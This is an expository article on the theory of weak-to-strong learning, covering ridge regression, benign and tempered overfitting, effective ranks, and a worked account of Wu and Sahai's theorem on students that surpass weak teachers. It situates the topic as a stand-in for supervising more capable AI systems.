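# Benign overfitting and ridge regularisation in weak-to-strong learning: what is proved, and under which assumptions

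## What is weak-to-strong learning, and why study it with linear models?

Weak-to-strong learning is the training of one machine-learning model on labels that come from another, less accurate one. The less accurate model is the teacher, and the model that learns from its labels is the student. Researchers study the arrangement because the student sometimes ends up more accurate than the teacher. Theorists have proved that this can happen, but mostly in simple settings: Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, observe that most of the theory concerns either abstract frameworks or linear and random-feature models. (A random-feature model is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that only a linear output layer learns.)

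A researcher first trains the teacher on n inputs with true labels, such as houses with their sale prices. The teacher then predicts labels for m new, unlabelled inputs, and these predictions are the weak labels. The student trains only on those m inputs and their weak labels. Finally, the researcher tests both models against true labels on another set of inputs. The weak-to-strong gain is the teacher's test error minus the student's.

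Unlabelled inputs are easy to collect, so the number of weak labels, m, is usually much larger than the number of true labels, n. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) sets m equal to n raised to a power above 1. With a power of 1.5, for example, 100 true labels correspond to 1,000 weak ones.

"Weak" here means less accurate, not necessarily smaller. In Wu and Sahai's model, the student has better features than the teacher. But in one setting of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the teacher and student have the same features and training rule, and differ only in the data they are trained on.

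*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the set-up as a stand-in for the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people, which is hard to study directly. Nobody can reliably check a million lines of intricate code, so human labels for such a system would contain errors. Burns and colleagues replaced the human with a small language model and the more capable system with a large one. Trained on the small model's labels, the large model usually outperformed the small one but did much worse than it would have with true labels. They also named two ways the stand-in may be too easy. Future systems will probably already represent human behaviour, including mistakes, which would make them more likely to imitate their supervisors' errors than today's large models are to imitate those of small ones. The large model's pretraining text also already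 contains examples of human-level performance, which may make that ability easier to draw out.

To measure success they trained a third model, the ceiling: the large model again, but with true labels. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where each term is a performance such as test accuracy. Suppose the teacher is right on 70% of test inputs, the student on 76% and the ceiling on 80%. The student has recovered 6 of the 10 missing points, so the PGR is 0.6. The same 6 points under a ceiling of 94% would give only 0.25, which makes PGR a poor guide to the absolute size of a gain. A student that merely equals its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. The measure is still in use: Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports its experiments on this scale. Theorems usually leave the ceiling out and compare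 student with teacher directly.

### What a guarantee has to establish

This gain seems puzzling. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives the example of a student that is 60% accurate and reaches 75% after training on the labels of a teacher that is 70% accurate. Training pushes the student towards the teacher's labels, and a student that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce the teacher's mistakes. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiments on open models, points out that such a student would have a PGR of 0.

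To outperform its teacher, a student has to depart from the teacher's labels, mainly where they are wrong. Suppose there are 100 test inputs with two possible labels, the teacher gets 30 wrong, and the student disagrees with the teacher on 10. With only two labels, the student is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong one. If 8 of the 10 disagreements fall on the teacher's mistakes, the student gets 70 + 8 − 2 = 76 inputs right. If only 3 do, it gets 70 + 3 − 7 = 66 right. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* makes the need to depart from the labels exact within its own framework, where the student's misfit to the teacher's labels quantifies its improvement over the teacher. Misfit alone does not guarantee improvement, as the second case shows, so a theorem also needs assumptions that place the disagreement on the teacher's errors.

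Those assumptions matter because a teacher's errors are systematic. A teacher that cannot recognise sarcasm will keep mislabelling sarcastic reviews, and adding more reviews will repeat the mistake. Burns and colleagues expected such input-dependent errors to be much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

A guarantee is a statement that, for a certain distribution of inputs, certain numbers of examples and features, and a certain training rule for each model, the student's test error is below the teacher's. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) defines weak-to-strong generalisation by this strict inequality, so a student with 29.9% error would qualify if its teacher had 30%. Wu and Sahai's definition is much more demanding, requiring the student's error to tend to zero as the data grow while the teacher's tends to one half, the error of random guessing. They also require that the student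 be able to represent the teacher's rule exactly. Otherwise, a student might avoid the teacher's mistakes only because it could not represent them, which would be a far less interesting result.

Many of these statements hold only in a limit. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let the number of features and both sample sizes grow in fixed proportion, then check by simulation that their formulas are accurate at moderate sizes too.

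### Linear models in small examples

Features are the numbers a model uses to represent an input before applying a linear rule. For a house, they might be floor area and number of rooms, each measured as a deviation from the average. Linear regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results to predict a number, such as the price. Analyses usually assume that the true labels arise in the same way, with y = xᵀβ + ε, where x is the list of features, β the true coefficients and ε noise that no model could predict. Linear classification computes the same kind of sum but keeps only its sign, positive for "expensive" and negative for "cheap". Halving every coefficient therefore changes the predicted prices but not the predicted classes.

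The feature covariance Σ is the matrix that records how much the features vary, singly and together. Suppose floor area and room count each have variance 5, in suitable units, and covariance 4, because large houses tend to have many rooms. The matrix then has eigenvalues 9 and 1. The first is the variance along the direction in which both features rise together, or overall size. The second is the variance along the direction in which one rises as the other falls, which separates houses with many small rooms from houses with a few large ones. A model with coefficients b has an excess error, meaning error beyond the unpredictable noise, of (b − β)ᵀΣ(b − β). Being off by 1 in the coefficient for overall size therefore adds 9 to the excess error, compared with 1 for the same mistake in the other direction.

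Ridge regression fits the coefficients while charging for their squared size. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, write it with a mean loss over the n examples: choose b to minimise

(1/n)‖y − Xb‖² + λ‖b‖²,

where the rows of X hold the examples' features and λ is the strength of the penalty. The solution has a closed form,

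b = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

with I the identity matrix. Some authors use a sum over examples instead of a mean. The term nλ then becomes λ, and the same value of λ stands for a penalty n times weaker. As an example, take a single feature and two houses, with feature values 1 and 2 and prices 2 and 4. Without a penalty the coefficient is 10/5 = 2 and the fit is exact. With λ = 2.5 it is 10/(5 + 2 × 2.5) = 1, half the size.

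A model is overparameterised when it has more features than training examples. Many sets of coefficients then fit the labels exactly, which is called interpolation. Suppose the only training example is a house with features (1, 2) and price 5. The coefficients (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all predict 5, and their squared norms are 25, 10 and 5. No interpolating coefficients have a squared norm below 5, so (1, 2) is the minimum-norm interpolator. The general formula is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, provided that no example's feature vector is a linear combination of the others'.

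Hastie and colleagues single out this solution for two reasons. It is the limit of ridge regression as λ goes to zero, which is why it is called "ridgeless" regression. Gradient descent on the squared error also converges to it, if it starts from zero with a small enough step, because every step adds only multiples of the training examples' feature vectors. Gradient descent therefore leads to small coefficients without an explicit penalty on their size.

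The same house illustrates bias and variance. Let the true coefficients be (3, 1), and let the two features now be uncorrelated with variance 1. The noiseless price is 3 + 2 = 5, so the minimum-norm interpolator is again (1, 2), and its excess error is (3 − 1)² + (1 − 2)² = 5. A model that always predicted zero would have an excess error of 10. The remaining 5 is bias, the error from what the model systematically misses: one house reveals the coefficients along one direction only. Variance is the error that comes from randomness in the training sample. If the price carries noise of variance 1, the noise leaks into the coefficients and adds 1/5 = 0.2 to the expected error. (Hastie and colleagues hold the training inputs fixed, so that only the label noise counts as random. Other analyses also average over the inputs, or over a random first layer.)

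In large problems with uncorrelated features of equal variance, increasing the number of features beyond the number of examples raises the bias and lowers the variance. For a total signal of 10 and noise of 1, the formulas of Hastie and colleagues give a bias of 5 and a variance of 1 with twice as many features as examples, and a bias of 8 and a variance of 0.25 with five times as many.

With these definitions the worry about imitation becomes a line of algebra. Suppose teacher and student use the same features, the teacher has learned coefficients b_t, and the rows of Z hold the m fresh inputs. In regression the weak labels are then Zb_t, with no noise added, and a ridge student with penalty λ_s arrives at

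b_s = (ZᵀZ + mλ_s I)⁻¹ZᵀZ b_t.

If λ_s is zero and there are enough fresh inputs to determine every coefficient, the matrices cancel and the student equals the teacher, so the gain is zero.

With a positive penalty, the student instead multiplies each of the teacher's coefficients by s/(s + λ_s), where s is the variance of the fresh inputs along that coefficient's eigenvector. For variances of 9 and 1 and λ_s = 1, the factors are 0.9 and 0.5, so a teacher with coefficients (2, 1) produces a student with (1.8, 0.5). If the true coefficients are (2, 0), the teacher's excess error is 1 and the student's is lower, at 9 × 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.61. If they are (2, 2), the teacher's excess error is still 1, but the student's is 9 × 0.04 + 2.25 = 2.61. The weak labels and the penalty are identical in both cases, so the student's data cannot be used to distinguish them. Every guarantee therefore needs assumptions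 about the true coefficients and the kind of error the teacher makes.

### From linear models to neural networks

Linear models are useful partly because a theorist can write down both the teacher and the student exactly, change one thing and trace the effect. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism* uses ridgeless regression for this reason. When the teacher and student differ only in their data, any improvement must come from the number of weakly labelled examples.

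Linear models also connect to neural networks more directly, in two ways. In the first, a researcher freezes a trained network and fits only a new linear layer on top of its internal activations. The activations are the features, and the model is exactly linear in the parameters it learns, however complicated the frozen part is. Wu and Sahai refer to this case when they mention linear probes, which are small linear models that researchers fit to a network's activations to interpret it. Random-feature models have the same structure, but their first layer is random instead of pretrained. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses teachers and students of this type.

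The second version concerns fine-tuning, in which all of a pretrained network's weights may change. Write f(x; θ) for the output on input x with weights θ, and θ₀ for the pretrained weights. If training moves the weights only a little, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weight change. The gradients play the part of features, one for every weight, which is also why such a model is normally overparameterised. A network with a single weight shows how the approximation behaves. Let f(x; θ) = θ²x and θ₀ = 3. Moving the weight to 3.1 gives 9.61x, and the linear formula gives 9.6x. Moving it to 4 gives 16x against 15x.

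Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of strength λ on the squared distance between the fine-tuned weights and the pretrained ones. In the linear approximation, with squared error, this is a ridge penalty on the coefficients. For a network whose outputs vary smoothly with its weights, they also bound how far the weights can move. After training time t, the bound is proportional to (1 − e^(−λt))/λ, so it never exceeds a fixed multiple of 1/λ. Without the penalty, the bound grows in proportion to t. A strong penalty, however, may keep the network too close to its starting point to learn the task.

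Small movement is not enough for the argument to hold. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) defines "kernel behaviour" by two conditions: each change in the output follows the linear formula, and the gradients stay about the same as before training. If the gradients drift, the network is changing its features as it learns, and a theorem about fixed features no longer describes it. Hastie and colleagues give the same warning about their own results, and add that learning the features could significantly change how an interpolating model behaves. The linear form holds exactly for a linear layer on frozen activations, but for full fine-tuning it is an assumption that experiments have supported in some settings and not in others.

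## How can a model fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well?

Deep networks can predict reasonably well even after fitting training sets in which many labels are wrong. Statistics textbooks warn that a model that fits every training label exactly will usually predict badly, because its coefficients then contain all of the labels' noise. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when a linear regression model can fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well. Overfitting is benign if a model interpolates noisy labels, meaning it fits them exactly, and its test error still approaches the best possible as the training sample grows. The noise here averages zero for every input and is independent across labels. A teacher's errors are not like this, but this section starts with the simpler case because the mechanism is easier to see.

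### Where the noise goes

Suppose there are n = 1,000 training examples. The features have variance 10,000 in each of ten directions and variance 1 in each of a million others, and the true labels depend only on the ten high-variance directions. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each low-variance feature be +1 or −1 with equal probability.

Suppose noise makes one training label too high by ε. The minimum-norm interpolator can fit this error almost entirely with the small features. It changes each of their coefficients by about ε/1,000,000, up if the feature is +1 on that example and down if it is −1. On that example, the million changes all raise the prediction and add up to ε. On a new input, the features' signs are unrelated to their signs on the training example, so the changes mostly cancel and typically leave about ε/1,000 (the square root of a million, times ε/1,000,000).

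If the noise has variance σ², the errors in all 1,000 labels add about 1,000 × σ²/1,000,000 = 0.001σ² to the expected error on a new input. With 2,000 small features instead of a million, the same calculation gives 0.5σ². The true figure is higher because, with so few features, fitting one label disturbs the fit to the others.

Some noise also gets into the ten large directions. The model estimates ten coefficients there from 1,000 examples, as in ordinary regression, which adds about 10σ²/1,000 = 0.01σ² to the prediction error.

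### Counting the small directions

Most feature covariances do not divide so neatly into large and small eigenvalues. Bartlett and colleagues handle the general case with two "effective ranks". Write s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … for the eigenvalues and leave out the first k. Then

r_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …) / s_{k+1},

R_k = (s_{k+1} + s_{k+2} + …)² / (s_{k+1}² + s_{k+2}² + …).

If the remaining eigenvalues are all equal, both ranks equal the number of remaining directions. If they are unequal, both ranks are smaller than that number. For example, the five eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give r₀ = 8/4 = 2 and R₀ = 64/20 = 3.2.

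The first rank determines where the "small" directions begin: k is the smallest number for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. The second rank then enters the bound. Up to constant factors, the noise contributes

σ²(k/n + n/R_k)

to the excess error. The term k/n is the cost of estimating k coefficients from n examples. The term n/R_k is the noise of n labels after it has spread over R_k directions. Bartlett and colleagues prove the bound from above and below, so the noise does little harm only if both terms are small. If k is more than a certain fraction of n, or if no k satisfies the condition, the excess error is at least a fixed fraction of σ².

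In the example, r₀ = 1,100,000/10,000 = 110, which is less than n. Leaving out nine of the ten large directions gives r₉ = 101, which is still too small, but leaving out all ten gives r₁₀ = 1,000,000. So k = 10, R_k is also a million, and the noise contributes about (0.01 + 0.001)σ² = 0.011σ². This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the theorem does not specify its constants. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, use a closed-form approximation to the test error with no unknown constants, which gives 0.0093σ² for this example.

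The model also has to learn the true coefficients. Bartlett and colleagues prove that it does when r₀ is small compared with n, and here r₀/n is 0.11. For a sequence of problems with growing n, they call the covariance benign if r₀/n, k/n and n/R_k all tend to zero. These conditions are hard to meet together, because there must be enough small directions to spread the noise, but their total variance must stay small relative to n.

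If the covariance is fixed and has infinitely many directions, the conditions for benign overfitting are very narrow. For eigenvalues of the form i^(−α) ln^(−β)(i + 1), overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. Even at α = 1.1, the eigenvalues fall too fast. The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than n. The main eigenvalues may then fall exponentially, provided that every direction also has a little extra variance, and that the total of this extra variance is small compared with n but not exponentially small. Bartlett and colleagues regard this as the more typical case.

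Even when the noise does little harm, the predictions may be poor. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) compares the interpolator with ridge regression at its best penalty. If some small k makes R_k large relative to n, the two are nearly equally accurate, whether or not the tuned ridge model can learn the target. If the labels in the example depended on the million small directions instead, 1,000 examples would be far too few for either model to predict well.

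### The built-in ridge penalty

The small directions also shrink the coefficients of the large ones. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign Overfitting in Ridge Regression*, analyse this effect for ridge regression with a sum over examples. Its solution can also be written as

b = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y,

where XXᵀ is the n × n matrix of inner products between the examples' feature vectors. This matrix is the sum of a part from the large directions, X_L X_Lᵀ, and a part from the small ones, X_S X_Sᵀ. In the example, every diagonal entry of the second part is 1,000,000, because each example has a million features equal to +1 or −1. The other entries are typically only about 1,000 in size, because the signs of different examples are unrelated. The second part is therefore close to 1,000,000 times the identity matrix, and the coefficients in the large directions are approximately

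b_L ≈ X_Lᵀ(X_L X_Lᵀ + (λ + 1,000,000)I)⁻¹y.

This is the formula for ridge regression on the ten large directions alone, with a penalty of λ + 1,000,000. In general, the effective penalty is λ plus the sum of the small eigenvalues.

Setting λ to zero thus leaves a penalty of 1,000,000 in place. This is equivalent to a penalty of 1,000,000/1,000 = 1,000 when the loss is averaged over the 1,000 examples. With 1,000 as λ, the shrinkage factor s/(s + λ) from the previous section is 10,000/11,000 for a large direction, so a coefficient in that direction keeps about 91% of its value. The missing 9% adds an error equal to 0.09², or about 0.8%, of the variance that this direction contributes to the true labels.

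Tsigler and Bartlett bound both the bias and the variance in terms of the effective penalty. Raising it increases the bias in the large directions and reduces the noise that reaches new predictions through the small ones. If the best total penalty is smaller than the built-in amount, the best explicit penalty is negative. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives a simple formula for a model with d₀ useful features, true coefficients β₀ and many pure-noise features. The best explicit penalty is

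λ = d₀σ²/‖β₀‖² − λ_w,

where the first term is the usual optimum without the noise features and λ_w is their built-in penalty. If the usual optimum is 50 and the noise features already supply 80, the best λ is −30.

A negative penalty reduces the error from shrinkage but increases the error from noise. In the running example, suppose the true labels have variance 10σ² before noise, and set the unknown constants in the bounds to one. With λ = 0, shrinkage contributes about 0.083σ² and noise 0.011σ², for a total of 0.094σ². Setting λ = −500,000 cancels half of the built-in penalty, so the model keeps about 95% of each large coefficient. Shrinkage then contributes 0.023σ² and noise 0.014σ², and the total falls to 0.037σ². If the true labels instead have variance 0.1σ², the same negative penalty raises the total from about 0.012σ² to 0.014σ². As λ approaches −1,000,000, the matrix in the formula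 comes close to having no inverse and the noise term grows without limit.

Whether a zero or negative penalty is best depends on the directions in which the target's coefficients lie. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, assume random coefficients that favour no direction. If the loss is averaged over examples and the noise has variance 1, the best penalty is γ/α², where γ is the ratio of features to training examples and α² is the expected squared norm of the coefficients. With twice as many features as examples and α² = 10, the best penalty is 0.2. It is positive for any feature covariance because, in this setting, directions in which the features vary little also carry signal that the model cannot fully learn.

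Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2021), in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*, consider coefficients that are larger in the high-variance directions. Interpolation can then predict better than ridge regression with any positive penalty, even with noisy labels, if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. Beyond the theory for linear models, *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) reports that a zero or negative penalty can also help in certain two-layer neural networks, and *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) cites experiments on real data in which a negative penalty was best.

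The built-in penalty is not always enough. If the eigenvalues fall quickly, the small ones have a small sum, and X_S X_Sᵀ is not close to a multiple of the identity. Tsigler and Bartlett's guarantee then requires a positive λ, although it can be tiny. In one of their examples, the eigenvalues fall exponentially, and the error tends to zero with a penalty that shrinks almost exponentially as n grows.

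### Why classification is more forgiving

Shrinkage does less damage in classification than in regression, because only the sign of the score counts. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, turn this observation into exact formulas for Gaussian features and a target that depends on one direction. Let the true score have variance 1. The model's score consists of a fraction a of the true score plus an unrelated remainder with standard deviation c (they call a "survival" and c "contamination"). Then

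regression error = (1 − a)² + c²,

classification error = 1/2 − arctan(a/c)/π.

Good regression requires a close to 1 and c close to 0. Good classification requires only that a be much larger than c.

The running example shows the difference if the variance of its ten large directions is reduced from 10,000 to 100 and the model is trained on noiseless scores. The built-in penalty is the same as before, but the prediction keeps only 100/1,100, or about 9%, of the true score. The rest of the prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.03. The regression error is about 0.83, hardly better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. But a/c is about 3, so the classifier assigns the wrong sign to only about 10% of inputs.

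For a covariance with two levels of variance, Muthukumar and colleagues prove that in a range of settings, the regression error tends to 1 and the classification error tends to 0 as n grows. Having more low-variance directions per example widens this range, because the spurious part of the score spreads over more directions. If the two variances are too close, the classification error tends to one half, which is no better than guessing.

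Wrong class labels do not change these limits, provided the errors are random and affect fewer than half of the labels. If each label is wrong with probability 0.1, the surviving fraction is multiplied by 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8, but the ratio a/c still tends to infinity in the same cases.

All of this concerns the minimum-norm fit to labels of +1 and −1, which comes from minimising squared error. Practitioners more often train classifiers with a logistic or hinge loss, which leads to the classifier with the widest margin between the classes. Muthukumar and colleagues show that with enough features, this classifier is the same minimum-norm solution, so it also fits every label exactly. For n = 1,000 examples and features of equal variance, about 70,000 features are enough to make this very likely.

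### Tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Many interpolating models neither reach the best possible error nor fail completely. Mallinar and colleagues call this tempered overfitting, and distinguish it from benign and catastrophic overfitting by the limit of the test error as n grows. In regression, overfitting is benign if the limit is the noise variance σ², tempered if it is larger but finite, and catastrophic if it is infinite. In classification, overfitting is catastrophic if the limit is the error of random guessing, and tempered if it is between that and the best possible error.

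They then ask which type occurs when the feature covariance is fixed and the penalty is zero. The answer depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall:

| Eigenvalues sᵢ | Limit of the test error | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(i log^α i), with α > 1 | σ² | benign |
| i^(−α), with α > 1 | ασ² | tempered |
| i^(−log i), or falling faster | infinite | catastrophic |

For example, with eigenvalues 1/i², the test error tends to 2σ² as the amount of data grows, so the excess error tends to the noise variance σ² rather than to zero. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, but simulations by Mallinar and colleagues agree with it.

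The effective ranks help explain the table. For eigenvalues 1/i², r_k is about k, so it reaches n only when k is about n, and the term k/n never becomes small. If each eigenvalue is half the one before, r_k is 2 for every k, so there are never enough small directions to spread the noise across. In the benign case with α = 2, r_k is about k ln k. If the constant in the definition of k is 1, k is about 190 for 1,000 examples and 88,000 for a million, so k/n falls only from 0.19 to 0.09.

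These results apply to kernel regression, which is linear regression on a possibly infinite list of features defined by a similarity function between inputs, the kernel. The Laplace kernel has eigenvalues that fall as i^(−(d+1)/d) for inputs of dimension d, so interpolation leaves an excess error of σ²/d that more data does not remove. For ten-dimensional inputs, this is 0.1σ². The smoother Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically. Mallinar and colleagues know of no familiar kernel that is benign without a penalty when the input dimension is fixed. Any fixed positive penalty makes all of these cases benign, provided that the kernel's features can represent the target and that the loss is a sum over examples. If the loss is a mean over examples, a fixed penalty leaves a bias that more data does not remove.

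Mallinar and colleagues' result differs from Bartlett and colleagues' more typical benign case because Mallinar and colleagues keep the covariance fixed as n grows, while Bartlett and colleagues let the number of directions grow faster than n. In the running example, interpolation does little harm with 1,000 examples. With 100,000 examples and the same million small directions, n/R_k rises to 0.1, and the error peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of features. The example is benign only in a sequence of problems where the number of small directions grows faster than the number of examples.

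Mallinar and colleagues also trained deep networks on images, some of which were deliberately given wrong labels. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, the test error of networks that fitted every label levelled off above the best possible value as the training set grew. The error was higher when more labels were wrong. On images of the digits 0 and 1, networks whose training was stopped early came close to zero test error, while those trained until they fitted every label showed the same tempered pattern.

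## Can a student that fits every weak label still beat its teacher?

A student that fits every weak label can still beat its teacher, at least in one linear model. Wu and Sahai prove that the student's test error in this model can tend to zero even when the weak labels are barely more accurate than coin flips. The student repeats every mistake the teacher made on the training inputs but makes almost none on new inputs. The harmless errors in the previous section were independent from one label to the next, but here they are systematic, because the teacher labels every input by the same fixed rule, which the student could represent exactly.

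### The two-level covariance

The task is binary classification, with labels +1 and −1. All features are Gaussian with mean zero, and the true label is the sign of a single feature. The teacher is the minimum-norm interpolator of n true labels. It then scores m = n^u fresh inputs, with u > 1, and the student receives only the sign of each score (a "hard" label). The student is the minimum-norm interpolator of these m signs. Wu and Sahai note that using the scores themselves would change only constant factors.

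The features have the two-level covariance that Muthukumar and colleagues used for true labels, with a few favoured high-variance features and many low-variance ones. Three exponents control how the covariance changes as n grows:

- p sets the number of features, n^p. It is above 1, so the model is overparameterised.
- r sets the number of favoured features, n^r. It is at least 0 and below 1, so there are fewer favoured features than examples.
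- q sets the favoured features' share of the total variance, n^(−q). A larger q means weaker favouring.

The total variance is n^p. Each favoured feature therefore has variance n^(p−q−r), and each of the others has variance of about 1. The definition requires q < p − r, so that a favoured feature has more variance than any of the others.

The sum q + r matters more than either exponent alone, because a single favoured feature holds a fraction n^(−(q+r)) of the total variance. As the previous section explained, the low-variance features act as a ridge penalty of about n^p. If q + r is above 1, a model trained on n examples shrinks the true score to about n^(1−q−r) of its size, a fraction that tends to zero as n grows. Regression then fails, but classification may still work. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that random label noise is harmless for every permitted choice of exponents, so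 a large regression error comes mainly from shrinkage.

The teacher has its own exponents, p_t, q_t and r_t. Wu and Sahai assume that its favoured features are a subset of the student's favoured features, and its low-variance features a subset of the student's low-variance features, with the variances rescaled. The feature that decides the true label is among the favoured features of both models. The student can therefore reproduce any linear rule the teacher could learn.

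For example, let n be 10,000, the student's exponents (p, q, r) be (2.4, 1.25, 0.25) and the teacher's be (2, 1.35, 0.25). Ignoring constants, the student has 4 billion features, of which 10 are favoured, with a variance of about 4,000. The teacher has 100 million features and favours the same 10, but with a variance of only about 40. Trained on 10,000 true labels, the student would keep about 1% of the true score and the teacher about 0.4%.

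### The theorem

Two combinations of the exponents determine what happens with true labels:

τ_s = p + 1 − 2(q + r) for the student's features,

τ_t = p_t + 1 − 2(q_t + r_t) for the teacher's.

If q_t + r_t is above 1, the teacher's test error tends to zero when τ_t is positive and to one half when τ_t is negative. The same holds for a model trained on n true labels with the student's features, with τ_s in place of τ_t.

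The theorem on weak labels requires q_t + r_t > 1 and two upper limits on the number of weak labels:

u < q + r,

u < (p + 1 + q + r − q_t − r_t)/2.

Under these conditions, Wu and Sahai state that the student's test error tends to

- zero, if u > q_t + r_t − min{1 − r, τ_s};
- one half, if u < q_t + r_t − min{1 − r, τ_s}.

If τ_t is also negative, the teacher's accuracy approaches chance, while the student's approaches 100% given enough weak labels. The proof shows why the success half of the theorem is better supported than the failure half.

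The first upper limit keeps the problem in the range where shrinkage would make regression fail. As a useful side effect, if u is below q + r, principal component analysis (the standard method for finding high-variance directions in data) cannot recover the favoured directions from the inputs alone, even with all n + m of them. The student's success therefore depends on the weak labels.

Wu and Sahai need the second upper limit for technical reasons, though they believe it is essentially tight. It never cuts into the range of success. It exceeds q + r by half of

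p + 1 − (q + r + q_t + r_t),

and the student can succeed only if this quantity is positive. Otherwise the number of weak labels required would already be above the first limit.

### Two worked settings

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Student's (p, q, r) | (2.4, 1.25, 0.25) | (2.1, 1.35, 0.25) |
| Teacher's (p_t, q_t, r_t) | (2, 1.35, 0.25) | (1.6, 1.15, 0.25) |
| q + r | 1.5 | 1.6 |
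| q_t + r_t | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| τ_s | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| τ_t | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Success requires u above | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| First upper limit on u | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Second upper limit on u | 1.65 | 1.65 |

In the first setting, τ_t = 2 + 1 − 2 × 1.6 = −0.2, so the teacher's accuracy approaches that of random guessing. For the student, τ_s = 2.4 + 1 − 2 × 1.5 = 0.4, which is smaller than 1 − r = 0.75, so the boundary is at u = 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. By the theorem, the student fails when u is below 1.2 and succeeds when u is between 1.2 and 1.5. Ignoring constants, for n = 10,000 the student succeeds with about 63,000 to 1,000,000 weak labels.

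This student would also have succeeded with the 10,000 true labels, since τ_s is positive. In the second setting, τ_s = 2.1 + 1 − 2 × 1.6 = −0.1, so a model with the student's better features tends towards random guessing if it learns from n true labels. The boundary for weak labels is at 1.4 + 0.1 = 1.5, and the student still succeeds with weak labels when u is between 1.5 and 1.6. With n = 10,000, that means between 1,000,000 and about 2.5 million weak labels.

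The student needs many weak labels because each is worth less than a true one. With m = n^u true labels, it would succeed for u above 2(q + r) − p, which is 1.1 in the second setting. About 25,000 true labels would therefore be enough in that setting, whereas the theorem requires a million weak ones. Wu and Sahai confirm that wherever the student succeeds with m weak labels, it would also succeed with m true ones.

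### How the signal survives

Take a new input and let z be the feature that decides its true label, scaled to variance 1. Since all the features are Gaussian, the student's score has the form

a·z + c·g,

where g is a standard normal variable independent of z. Here a is the survival and c the contamination. By the error formula from the previous section, the student's accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(a/c)/π.

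The formula follows from plotting each input as a point in the plane with coordinates z and g. The true classes meet along the line z = 0, and the student's classes meet along the line a·z + c·g = 0. The student is wrong only in the two wedges between these lines. Inputs are equally likely to lie in every direction from the origin, so the error rate is the angle between the lines, arctan(c/a), divided by π. A ratio a/c of 1 gives an accuracy of 75%, and a ratio of 10 gives about 97%. The proof determines whether a/c tends to infinity or to zero.

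It is easiest to begin with true labels. The minimum-norm coefficients are Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, and the low-variance features make XXᵀ close to n^p times the identity matrix. Each coefficient is then roughly a sum over the training examples of feature times label, divided by n^p. For the feature that decides the label, every term in the sum is positive, so the sum grows like n. For any other feature, the terms have random signs and the sum grows only like √n. The variance of a feature then multiplies its part in the score, because the feature's scale enters once through the coefficient and once through the new input. Ignoring constants, this gives

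- a survival of n^(1−q−r);
- contamination from the other favoured features, equal to the survival times √(n^r/n);
- contamination from the low-variance features, equal to √(n/n^p).

The survival exceeds the first kind of contamination by a factor of n^((1−r)/2) and the second by n^(τ/2), where τ is p + 1 − 2(q + r) for the features in question. Wu and Sahai's printed error formula has n^τ instead, but the bounds in their proof give n^(τ/2). The two terms in the theorem's minimum, 1 − r and τ_s, come from these two kinds of contamination.

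For the teacher in the first setting, the survival is about 0.004 and the contamination about 0.01. Their ratio is 0.4, so the teacher is right on about 62% of new inputs, which is well above guessing. Its accuracy approaches the limit slowly and would still be about 53% with ten billion true labels.

For the student, m replaces n, and the ratio also depends on the alignment ρ, the correlation between the teacher's score and z. The sum for the label-deciding feature grows like ρm instead of m, while the sums for most other features still grow like √m. The student's ratio is therefore ρ times the ratio that m true labels would give. Because the ratio for true labels grows in proportion to √m, a student can make up for low alignment with more labels, though it needs four times as many if the alignment is half as large.

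A teacher close to guessing can therefore still be useful. Suppose a teacher labels 100,000 inputs and is right 51% of the time. It gets about 51,000 right, 1,000 more than coin flips would on average, while the typical random variation in that count is only about 160. For m labelled inputs, Wu and Sahai give a minimum advantage over guessing of order 1/√m. This is necessary but not sufficient, because the student also has to pick out the right feature from billions of others.

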